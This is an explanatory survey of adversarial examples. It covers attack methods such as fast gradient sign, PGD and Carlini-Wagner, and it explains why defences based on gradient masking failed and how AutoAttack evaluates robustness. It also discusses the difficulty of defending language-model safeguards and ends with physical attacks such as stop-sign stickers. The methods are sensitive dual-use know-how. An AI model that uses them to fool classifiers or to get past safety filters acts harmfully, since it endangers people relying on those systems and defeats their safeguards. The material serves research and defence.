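# Adversarial examples: why classifiers can still be fooled, and what can be guaranteed about their outputs

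## What is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered so that a trained classifier gets it wrong, while a person would still get it right. The best-known cases are photographs. A program that labels a picture correctly may label an altered copy "ostrich", although nobody could tell the two apart by eye. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) lists speech recognition and language processing among the other fields where researchers have found this weakness.

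Most research on adversarial examples concerns deep neural networks, which are functions built from many layers of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled examples sets their weights, the numbers used in that arithmetic. Researchers found the weakness in these networks in 2013 and have not yet eliminated it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judge that networks are still far less robust than human vision.

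### Images, scores and gradients

A classifier takes a list of numbers and returns a class. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cat, truck and airplane. Each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. An image is therefore a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which programmers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. Call this list $x$. It is a point in a cube with 3,072 dimensions, as is every other image of that size.

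The network turns $x$ into ten raw scores called logits, $z_1(x), \dots, z_{10}(x)$, one for each class. The prediction, $f(x)$, is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into ten positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as the network's confidence in each class. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the prediction changes, so the two highest logits tie there. The boundary divides the cube into regions, and the prediction for an image depends only on which region its point lies in.

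Training requires a measure of error on a single image. This is the loss, $L(x, y)$, which is small when the network gives the correct class $y$ high confidence and large when it gives $y$ low confidence. During training, a computer works out how the loss responds to each weight and adjusts the weights to bring the loss down. The same calculus also works on the input. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value, and each is the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. For a small change $\delta$ to the image,

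$$L(x+\delta,\, y) \approx L(x, y) + \nabla_x L \cdot \delta .$$

An attacker can therefore leave the weights alone, move the image instead, and read off from the gradient which way to push each value.

The size of a change depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm of $\delta$ is the largest change to any one of the 3,072 numbers. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255. Image files normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move every value by up to eight steps. Moving all 3,072 values by eight steps gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. By comparison, two points picked at random in the cube have an expected squared distance of 512, as Salvatore and colleagues note, so they typically lie more than 22 apart.

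### The definition

Let $x$ be an image whose correct class is $y$, and let ε be the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker is allowed. The altered image $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon ,$$

where the norm is ℓ∞ or ℓ2, as stated, and $x+\delta$ stays inside the cube so that it is still a valid image. The interesting case is the one where $f(x) = y$, so that the network was right before the change.

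The informal definition depends on a person's judgment, which the formula replaces with the limit ε. Changing each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255 seldom alters what anyone sees in a photograph, so researchers count any change of class within that limit as the network's mistake. This is convenient but rough, because a strip of tape on a road sign exceeds any small ℓ∞ limit yet leaves the sign legible. In domains where pixel distance is meaningless, researchers use other measures, such as the number of words a spammer adds to a message.

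The change also doesn't have to be the smallest one that works. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, call the belief that it does the main misconception about such attacks. Finding the smallest change that flips a prediction is a good way to study how unstable a network is. But an attacker with a budget of ε has no reason to use less than all of it, and will prefer an input on which the network is confidently wrong. They recommend measuring accuracy at a series of growing budgets, because the classifier that is more accurate on unaltered data may be more fragile under attack.

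### Threat models and the two accuracies

A claim that a classifier is robust means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. The attacker may want any wrong class, or one wrong class in particular. The permitted changes are usually a norm and an ε. (Some attackers tamper with the training data instead, which is a separate problem called poisoning.)

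With white-box access, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights, and can compute the gradient directly. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows something about the target. Anyone attacking an animal classifier, for example, knows that it takes pixels as input and was trained on pictures of animals. The attacker can therefore collect similar pictures, train a substitute network, attack it with white-box access, and try the results on the real target.

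Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under every change within the budget. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the budget also allows no change. It is also much harder to measure. If each of the 3,072 values can take 17 levels (eight up, eight down, or unchanged), a single image has roughly $10^{3780}$ permitted versions, too many for any computer to check. Researchers instead run a set of strong attacks and count the images on which every attack fails. A better attack might succeed on some of those images, so the result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

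A classifier can have high clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues use a standard CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% at the usual budget of 8/255. Measured robust accuracy is generally an upper bound on the true figure, but this 0% is exact because accuracy cannot be negative.

### From spam filters to deep networks

Spammers were exploiting this weakness before academics had a theory of it. A statistical spam filter learns from past mail how strongly each word counts for or against a message, and adds up the evidence. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) noted that spammers had learned to evade such filters by inserting innocent words, and modelled the contest as a game. Each change has a cost to the spammer, because it can make the message less effective at selling the product. The spammer's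 best move is the set of changes with the lowest total cost that brings the message's score below the filter's threshold. They called the result the "minimum cost camouflage", meaning the nearest message that the filter classifies as innocent, with distance measured by cost. Replacing words with pixels and cost with a norm gives something close to the modern definition.

The attack's success depended heavily on which words the spammer added. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes two attacks on his own filter that he had presented at a conference in 2004. In the first, he padded spam with random words, and the filter let through 0.04% of the messages. In the second, he used a hidden remote image to learn which messages had arrived, and trained a second filter on those. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a short list of words that would get spam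 past the filter. According to Graham-Cumming, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) also found random words useless and words typical of legitimate mail effective.

The early theory dealt mainly with linear classifiers, whose decision boundary is flat, and some researchers hoped that a curved boundary would be harder to evade. Biggio and Roli quote a 2013 study of a detector for malicious PDF files, in which the most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of the files. The study attributed this to the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli think the attack rarely worked because it suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this detector.

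The stronger attack came from Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper posted online later. They altered a malicious file step by step, following the gradient of the classifier's score, until the classifier labelled the file legitimate or the changes reached a set limit. Their detectors used counts of keywords in PDF files, and the attacker could only add keywords because removing content tends to break a PDF. Five to ten additions nearly always got a file past a linear detector. The attack was only slightly less successful when the attacker had no access to the detector and trained a substitute on 100 files. The basic attack worked less well on neural networks, because their score was almost flat in places and the gradient there gave no useful direction. Adding a term that drew the file towards known legitimate files allowed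 the search to continue.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) described the same phenomenon and coined the term "adversarial examples". According to Biggio and Roli, the team was trying to understand what networks had learned and expected that changing a prediction would take visible changes to the object or its background. Instead, for every network they studied and every image they tried, they found an altered version that changed the prediction but was hard to tell from the original. On AlexNet, then a leading image network, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps out of 255.

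They also found that some of the examples they made for one network transferred to another, causing errors there too. To measure this, they split 60,000 training images of handwritten digits into two halves. They trained a network on the first half and made adversarial versions of separate test digits for it. They then gave these digits to two other networks, one trained on the same half but with different layer sizes, and one with the same layer sizes but trained on the other half. The table gives the share of digits that these two networks got wrong.

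| Change to the test digits | Same half, different layer sizes | Other half, same layer sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest adversarial change (average size 0.062) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of size 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial change enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At the smallest size, in the first row, adversarial examples seldom fooled a network trained on different data, though they still did more harm than noise. The usual summary, that adversarial examples transfer between networks, slightly overstates that result. At the larger size, the examples clearly transferred, while noise barely raised the error rate above the roughly 2% that both networks had on unaltered digits. The networks were small and the task was easy, so the rates may not hold elsewhere, but the experiment ruled out the idea that each example is a quirk of one training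 run.

### The average and the worst case

The failures occur at particular points near particular images, and most of the points around them are harmless. Szegedy and colleagues found that, as with the spam filters, a small chosen change did more damage than a large random one. When they added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, the classifier still got 51% right. On adversarial versions with about a sixteenth as much distortion, the networks they were designed to fool got none right.

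The change need not be tailored to the image, however. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes single, nearly invisible patterns that each change a network's prediction on most images they are added to, including images not used to compute the pattern. The altered images are still special points that do not appear in an ordinary test set.

A high test score offers little protection against adversarial examples because clean accuracy estimates the chance that the classifier is right on an input drawn from the same source as the test set. A set of inputs that turns up once in a billion draws can change that chance by at most a billionth, even if every test image has a member of the set very close to it. Szegedy and colleagues suggested, as a possible explanation, that adversarial inputs are extremely improbable yet close to virtually every test case, somewhat as the rational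 numbers are scattered among the reals. They said they did not know how common such inputs are.

Robust accuracy measures the worst case over the permitted changes to each test image, then averages over the images. A robust accuracy of 70% means that the classifier gets three in ten test images wrong under some permitted change, or with no change at all. Even 100% would prove nothing about an image outside the test set.

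Average accuracy is a good measure for a classifier that sorts holiday photographs, but not for a safety-critical classifier, where a single wrong answer can injure or kill someone. A collision-avoidance network takes in the position and speed of a nearby aircraft and selects an advisory to the pilot, such as a turn, and the wrong turn can cause a collision. A driving system that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign may enter a junction without braking. A network that classifies a scan of a malignant tumour as benign may delay treatment until it is too late.

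With signs and scans, the obvious worry is an attacker. The aircraft system takes a handful of measurements rather than thousands of pixels, so a fleet in service for long enough could plausibly run into a bad combination by chance. In either case, the engineer wants to know what the system will do on that input, and she can't learn that from a percentage. But she may not need a perfect classifier to find out. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats robustness as a property of the model and safety as a property of the whole system, and a system can be safe even if its model is vulnerable.

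## How are adversarial inputs found, and why have most defences failed?

To find an adversarial input, an attacker searches the images within the budget ε for one with a high loss. She can't try them all, so she usually follows the gradient. Many defences failed because they made the gradient useless to her without removing the adversarial examples.

### One step along the gradient

Write $g_i$ for the gradient's entry for the $i$-th colour value, and suppose for the moment that the estimated rise in the loss, $\nabla_x L \cdot \delta = \sum_i g_i \delta_i$, is exact. The attacker may choose each $\delta_i$ freely between −ε and ε, so she can maximise the sum one term at a time. She pushes a value up by the full ε if its $g_i$ is positive, and down by the full ε if it is negative:

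$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

The loss then rises by $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this as the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient calculation. The method changes even colour values with very little influence by the full $\varepsilon$, because the ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change and doesn't increase when more values change by the same amount.

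A linear score shows how much the alignment matters. Take a score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$ with 3,072 weights, each of size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and suppose the program answers "cat" whenever the score is above zero. With ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314, changing one colour value moves the score by 0.01 × 0.0314, which is about 0.0003. If every change has the sign that lowers the score, the total is

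$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96 ,$$

and every image that scored between 0 and 0.96 stops being a cat. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel. The expected shift is zero and its typical size (the standard deviation) is $\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times 8/255$, or about 0.017. The two changes have exactly the same size in both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ2 norm, yet one does about 55 times as much as the other.

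The gap widens with the number of inputs, because the aligned shift grows in proportion to that number and the random shift only with its square root. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same weights and budget give an aligned shift of 47 and a random shift of 0.12. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to this near-linear behaviour, a claim examined in a later section.

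For a linear classifier with two classes, the method finds the most damaging change possible within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the method raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. That budget is large, but people can still read the altered digits because the images are almost pure black and white. The method also worked on networks that are far from linear overall. One deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those errors.

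### Many small steps

In a deep network, the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to what happens eight steps away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) described it as the most popular test of robustness. For an ℓ∞ budget, it runs as follows:

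1. Start from a random image within ε of the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every colour value by a small step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry.
4. Pull any value that has left the permitted range back to the edge of it. (This is the projection.)
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

As a formula, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

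$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big).$$

If a colour value starts at 100 and the budget is 8, it must stay between 92 and 108. If a step moves the value from 107 to 109, the projection returns it to 108. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the total change to length ε if it is longer.

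Attack settings vary. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used 20 steps of a quarter of ε each and three random starts, counting the attack as successful if any of the three worked. Other evaluators use hundreds or thousands of steps. Durgule also recorded how the loss rose during the attack. The average curves looked much alike for models with quite different robust accuracies, so checking that the curve looks normal can't replace counting errors. The experiment was small, using one compact network and pictures of clothing.

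### The smallest change that works

PGD spends a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked instead for the smallest change that succeeds. As Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write the objective, the attacker chooses the altered image $x'$ to maximise

$$L(x', y) - \lambda \,\|x' - x\| .$$

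λ sets how heavily the search penalises changes to the image. If λ is too high, the search barely changes the image and the classifier stays right, but if it is too low, the attack succeeds with a bigger change than it needed. The attacker therefore runs the search many times, halving the range of possible λ each time, and keeps the smallest change that fooled the classifier.

Szegedy and colleagues had already traded distortion against loss in much this way. Carlini and Wagner compared several choices of $L$ and found that the choice can matter enormously. The loss now known by their names uses the logits directly:

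$$L(x', y) = \max_{i \neq y} z_i(x') - z_y(x').$$

This is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, so it is positive exactly when the classifier errs. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the softmax confidence in the correct class. Its gradient is

$$(p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i .$$

When the network is almost certain of the right answer, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so the whole expression is nearly zero. The attacker therefore gets the least guidance on the images the network is most confident about. The logit loss doesn't have this problem. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner fooled a large image network by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which is one step out of 255.

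### Searching without the gradient

Besides attacking a substitute network, an attacker with black-box access can query the target directly. If the target returns its scores, she can estimate the gradient by raising and lowering each colour value slightly and comparing the two results. Estimating one gradient this way takes 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image, so practical attacks usually probe directions that change many values together. If the target returns only a class, she can start with an image that already gets the wrong class and move it towards the original while the class stays wrong.

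These searches are slow, but Tramèr and colleagues note that even an attack that sees only the predicted class can match a gradient attack if it runs long enough. They consider transfer from a substitute model weaker. Two networks with the same design but different random starting weights can end up quite different inside, and even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so withstanding them is weak evidence that a defence works.

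### Hiding the gradient

A gradient attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the allowed perturbation size, or because one exists but the gradient doesn't lead to it. The measured robust accuracy is the same in both cases.

Multiplying a classifier's logits by 20 can produce the second situation. The highest logit is still the highest, so the predictions are the same on every image, and so are the adversarial examples. But if the correct logit used to lead by 10, it now leads by 200, and the confidence in each other class is at most $e^{-200}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The cross-entropy gradient is then all zeros, and PGD makes no progress. Researchers call this gradient masking. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence on which nearly every gradient entry was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant before the attack was enough to give a much more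 accurate estimate of the defence's robustness.

Gradient masking can also occur in a network with no component that obviously interferes with gradients. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a classifier with an ordinary convolutional network added in front. On a sample of CIFAR-10 images, the classifier's measured accuracy under attack was 90.8%, although its true robust accuracy was under 20%.

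Defensive distillation was the best-known early defence to fail. The defender trains a network with a softened softmax, which divides the logits by a constant before turning them into confidences. She then records that network's confidences on the training images and trains a second network of the same design to reproduce them. Researchers hoped that these softer labels would stop the second network from overfitting and so remove its blind spots. In early tests, the success rate of existing attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%. On 19 July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also withstood the fast gradient sign method.

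The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained why in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. Distillation had made the numbers going into the softmax much larger, with the same effect as multiplying the logits by 20. They scaled those numbers back down, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and made the network assign their chosen wrong class to 96.4% of handwritten digits, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their later attacks succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. They also avoided the need for the hidden gradient by making high-confidence adversarial examples for an undefended network and transferring them to the distilled one.

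### Nine defences in 2018

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defences at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without proof. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence's design made the gradient missing, random or numerically useless. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, each under the threat model its designers had chosen.

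The table gives three of the seven, each with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, about 8/255. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Defence | What spoils the gradient | Remedy | Accuracy reported | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | A stepped code replaces each colour value | A smooth stand-in for the code | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | The image changes at random before each prediction | Averaging the gradient over many random draws | 32.8% | 0% |
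| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | A long cleaning procedure comes before the classifier | A smooth stand-in for the cleaning | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding turns a value of 0.66 into the ten digits 1111110000. A slight change to the value usually leaves the digits unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The attackers used the real encoding to compute the prediction, but replaced it with a smooth function of similar shape to compute the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. To attack random resizing, they averaged the gradients from many random versions of the image. The designers of the resizing defence had dismissed a stronger attack of this sort as computationally impossible.

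Thermometer encoding was also combined with adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked images. The reported accuracy was 80%, but the new attack reduced it to 30%, which was worse than adversarial training on its own. The original results already included a warning sign, because examples transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%, further than the white-box attack did. An attacker with full access to the model should never do worse than one without it.

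Athalye and colleagues list other signs that a defence is obscuring gradients. A single-step attack may succeed more often than one that takes many steps, random guessing may find adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, or allowing larger changes may not raise the success rate. An attack with no limit on the change should succeed on every image because it can replace the whole picture, so if it fails on some, the attack is broken. A defence can obscure gradients without showing any of these signs.

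The two defences that held up both used adversarial training, but neither came close to full protection. One kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, and the other kept 15% at about half that budget.

### Thirteen defences in 2020

By 2020 the designers of nearly every new defence were testing it with adaptive attacks, which are built with knowledge of the particular defence. To check whether the results had become trustworthy, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from three leading conferences. They circumvented all thirteen, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of a network with no defence. They chose the defences for the variety of their ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for the whole field. But they dropped none after seeing the results, and all the designers who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

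One defence, k-Winners Take All, deliberately hid the gradient. It kept only the largest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero, so that a tiny change to the image made the scores jump. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy against attacks of 20 to 40 steps when it was combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the overall slope by averaging over 20,000 random perturbations around each image, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

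Other defences failed for simpler reasons. One passed its outputs through $\log(\exp(y))$, which does nothing in exact arithmetic but makes the gradients unstable on a computer. Removing that step broke the defence. Another was random enough to misclassify unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could keep submitting the same image until it was misclassified. A detector that was supposed to catch 71.4% of adversarial inputs caught none of those designed to look normal to it.

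Breaking these defences required no new technique. Designers had often tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without asking what would break their own. They also can't prove robustness by trying attacks, because a single success refutes the claim however many other attacks have failed. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

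### AutoAttack

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gave researchers guidelines, but Croce and Hein found that even teams that tried to follow them could end up with a poor evaluation. They therefore tried to automate as much of the evaluation as they could with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

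Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. They start with a step of twice ε. At set checkpoints, they halve it if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. After halving it, they resume from the best image found. One version uses cross-entropy as its loss, and the other uses the difference between logits divided by the spread among the leading logits, so multiplying every logit by 20 doesn't change the loss. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest successful change. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box search of 5,000 queries and needs no gradient.

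Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack became the standard test through RobustBench, a public leaderboard that covered more than 120 defences by 2022. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard shows each defence's AutoAttack score beside its best known accuracy. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as RobustBench's standard tool.

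AutoAttack can be much stronger than plain PGD. For one training method on CIFAR-10, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports an accuracy of 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, at the usual budget. However, papers don't always run the same version of AutoAttack. To save computing time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40, which it estimates makes its scores about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's. The difference is harmless when every model in a comparison takes the same shortened test, but it could matter if someone compares the scores with the leaderboard's.

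The more serious mistake is to treat AutoAttack as conclusive. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that obfuscated gradients are unlikely to inflate its results, because AutoAttack combines several attacks, including one that uses no gradients. This argument has some support. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* reports that AutoAttack worked well on a group of randomly chosen models that had appeared robust to standard PGD. But there is a clear counterexample to the argument.

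Ensemble Everything Everywhere is a defence that feeds a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, then combines the predictions of several layers using a rule called CrossMax. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that the defence kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but only 54.0% under ordinary PGD with 500 steps. The team then replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that simpler version and used the resulting images against the real defence, which cut accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over random draws lowered it to 27.5%, and more steps, more draws and a logit-based loss lowered it to 11.3%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, accuracy fell from 47.9% to about 14%.

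These figures come from 100 test images, so they are uncertain by a few points, but the gap is much larger. The defence had also looked convincing because attacks on it produced changes that resembled the target class, such as cat-like features when the target was "cat". This is typical of robust models, but it turned out not to be evidence of robustness. Attackers can also make mistakes. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found a bug in the first version of the study that allowed changes up to ten times the budget.

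A simple check would have shown that the original evaluation was inadequate. The evaluator rebuilds the network's last layer so that every image has an adversarial example nearby, then runs the same attack on the modified network. An adequate attack should find an adversarial example for every image, but the one used to evaluate this defence succeeded only 60% of the time.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey by an independent researcher, also cites a rival attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences, and work from 2025 in which a family of defences that clean images with a generative model collapsed once the attackers computed the gradients correctly. The survey should be read with some care, because it claims that AutoAttack exposed overestimates of more than ten points in most cases, whereas Croce and Hein counted 13 models out of more than 50. They proposed AutoAttack only as a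 minimal test for new defences. A low score is good evidence that a defence is weak, but a high score on an unusual design is mostly a reason to attack it by hand.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could break published defences on its own. The best agent broke 75% of the defences written as homework exercises, but only 13% of those in researchers' actual code. A stronger model broke 54% and 21%, respectively. Success on the exercises was therefore a poor guide to success on real code. The models tested date from early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

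### Language models

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that research on adversarial inputs has become harder since it moved from image classifiers to large language models, and that another decade of it may bring no meaningful progress. Recent defences of language-model safeguards have also failed when tested with attacks adapted to them.

Part of their argument is about definitions. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the class is wrong and the change is within ε. For a language model, success usually means getting a "harmful" answer, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. There is also no natural limit on the input, because a harmful answer is a failure whatever the input was, so researchers generally let the attacker write anything.

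Adversarial inputs are also harder to find in text, because a word can't be moved by a small amount along a gradient as a colour value can. Rando and colleagues report that people still found worse failures than automatic methods did. On image classifiers, automatic attacks had long since overtaken people. This difference also weakens defences, because adversarial training relies on a good supply of worst-case inputs and mathematical proofs rely on a precise limit to what the attacker may change.

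Evaluation is harder as a result. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer was harmful, and that model can be wrong or vulnerable to attack itself. A model that refuses every request would look perfectly safe, so researchers must also measure usefulness, which has no single test. Companies also update many leading models without notice, so one team may be unable to repeat another's experiment.

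Rando and colleagues answer several objections, including some researchers' view that the problems look harder only because the field has turned from toy problems to real ones. They agree that small pixel changes were always a simplification, and that demonstrating a serious real-world weakness is worthwhile even when nobody can define it exactly. For scientific progress, though, they want narrow problems with precise rules. The history of image defences gives them some support. Precise rules allowed Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues to show that particular claims were false, although ten years of such rules didn't produce a robust classifier.

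Another objection is that preventing harmful answers should be simpler than classifying images, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs. Rando and colleagues reply that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, which makes it very hard to define what the model must never output, or to check that it never does. Others would rely on several layers of protection around the model. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users in practice, but worry that outsiders can't properly test complicated, secret systems.

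Rando and colleagues see little improvement in how newer models withstand worst-case attacks, and a rare success does more damage as models become more capable. They think the most common objection, that newer models are harder to attack than older ones, may well be true of the average attack.

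## How much do adversarial inputs threaten systems in use?

In most of the attacks described so far, researchers controlled every pixel and often had full access to the network. Attackers outside the laboratory seldom have that control or access. How much harm they can do depends on which inputs they can control and on what else must go wrong before a classifier's error causes harm.

It helps to separate four cases. In the first, an attacker edits the pixels of a digital file, which requires a way to get that file to the classifier. In the second, she alters a physical object with a sticker, a patch or projected light, and relies on a camera to pick up the change. The third covers the many attacks in which she has no reason to hide what she has done. In the fourth, the classifier fails on an ordinary input with no attacker present.

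### Digital files and medical scans

Pixel-level attacks are most plausible against services that accept uploaded files. Researchers have reported black-box success rates of over 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks made directly on cloud services were less effective, and attributes the gap to common mistakes in earlier studies.

Medical imaging is a more worrying case, because the person who supplies the file may also profit from the error. Finlayson and Kohane (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, attacked classifiers from three clinical domains and succeeded at high rates with both white-box and black-box access. They argue that medicine may be uniquely susceptible, partly because the way people pay for healthcare already creates incentives for fraud. If an insurer uses a classifier to check scans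 before it pays for a procedure, a clinic that earns money from the procedure could alter a scan before sending it in. The patient may then undergo a treatment she doesn't need. A drug company might have a similar motive if a classifier judged the scans in its trial.

This is also one of the few cases where the change would have to be invisible, since an auditor might look at the scan later. But a dishonest clinic could more easily send in a scan from another patient who has the disease, which would fool both the auditor and the classifier.

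Medical images may be easier to attack than ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) credits this finding to Ma and colleagues' *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019), which proposed two reasons. Medical images are full of fine, complex detail, which may make the loss unusually sensitive to small changes. The networks were also mainly designed for natural photographs and may be larger than the medical task requires. The 2025 paper studies attacks on medical questionnaires, where an attacker alters a patient's answers but must keep them medically plausible.

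### Printed objects and stickers

An attacker who can't edit the image file has to rely on a camera to capture her change. If she alters pixel values by only one or two steps out of 255, the change may be too faint for a printer to reproduce or a camera sensor to record. She also doesn't control the distance, the angle or the light. Early printed adversarial examples often stopped fooling the classifier when the viewpoint changed.

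Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this by optimising over many simulated views at once. Let $t$ be a random view, with its own rotation, distance, lighting and camera noise, and let $y^*$ be the wrong class the attacker wants. She chooses the altered surface $x'$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\log P(y^* \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\big],$$

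where $P$ is the network's confidence, $d$ is the visible difference from the original object and λ sets how much that difference counts. With white-box access to a standard ImageNet network, the team 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with altered colours and took 100 photographs of each. The network classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and correctly in only 2. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59 and correctly in 10. It had no trouble with unaltered prints of the same objects.

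Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, used a similar method on a real stop sign. They confined the change to a few black and white stickers that could pass for graffiti, and penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce. They photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, then filmed it from a car approaching at up to 20 mph and tested every tenth frame. They had built both target classifiers and had white-box access to them. The table gives the share of images that each classifier assigned to the chosen wrong class.

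| Classifier and clean accuracy | Chosen wrong class | Still photographs | Frames from the moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN, 91% | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| GTSRB-CNN, 95.7% | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

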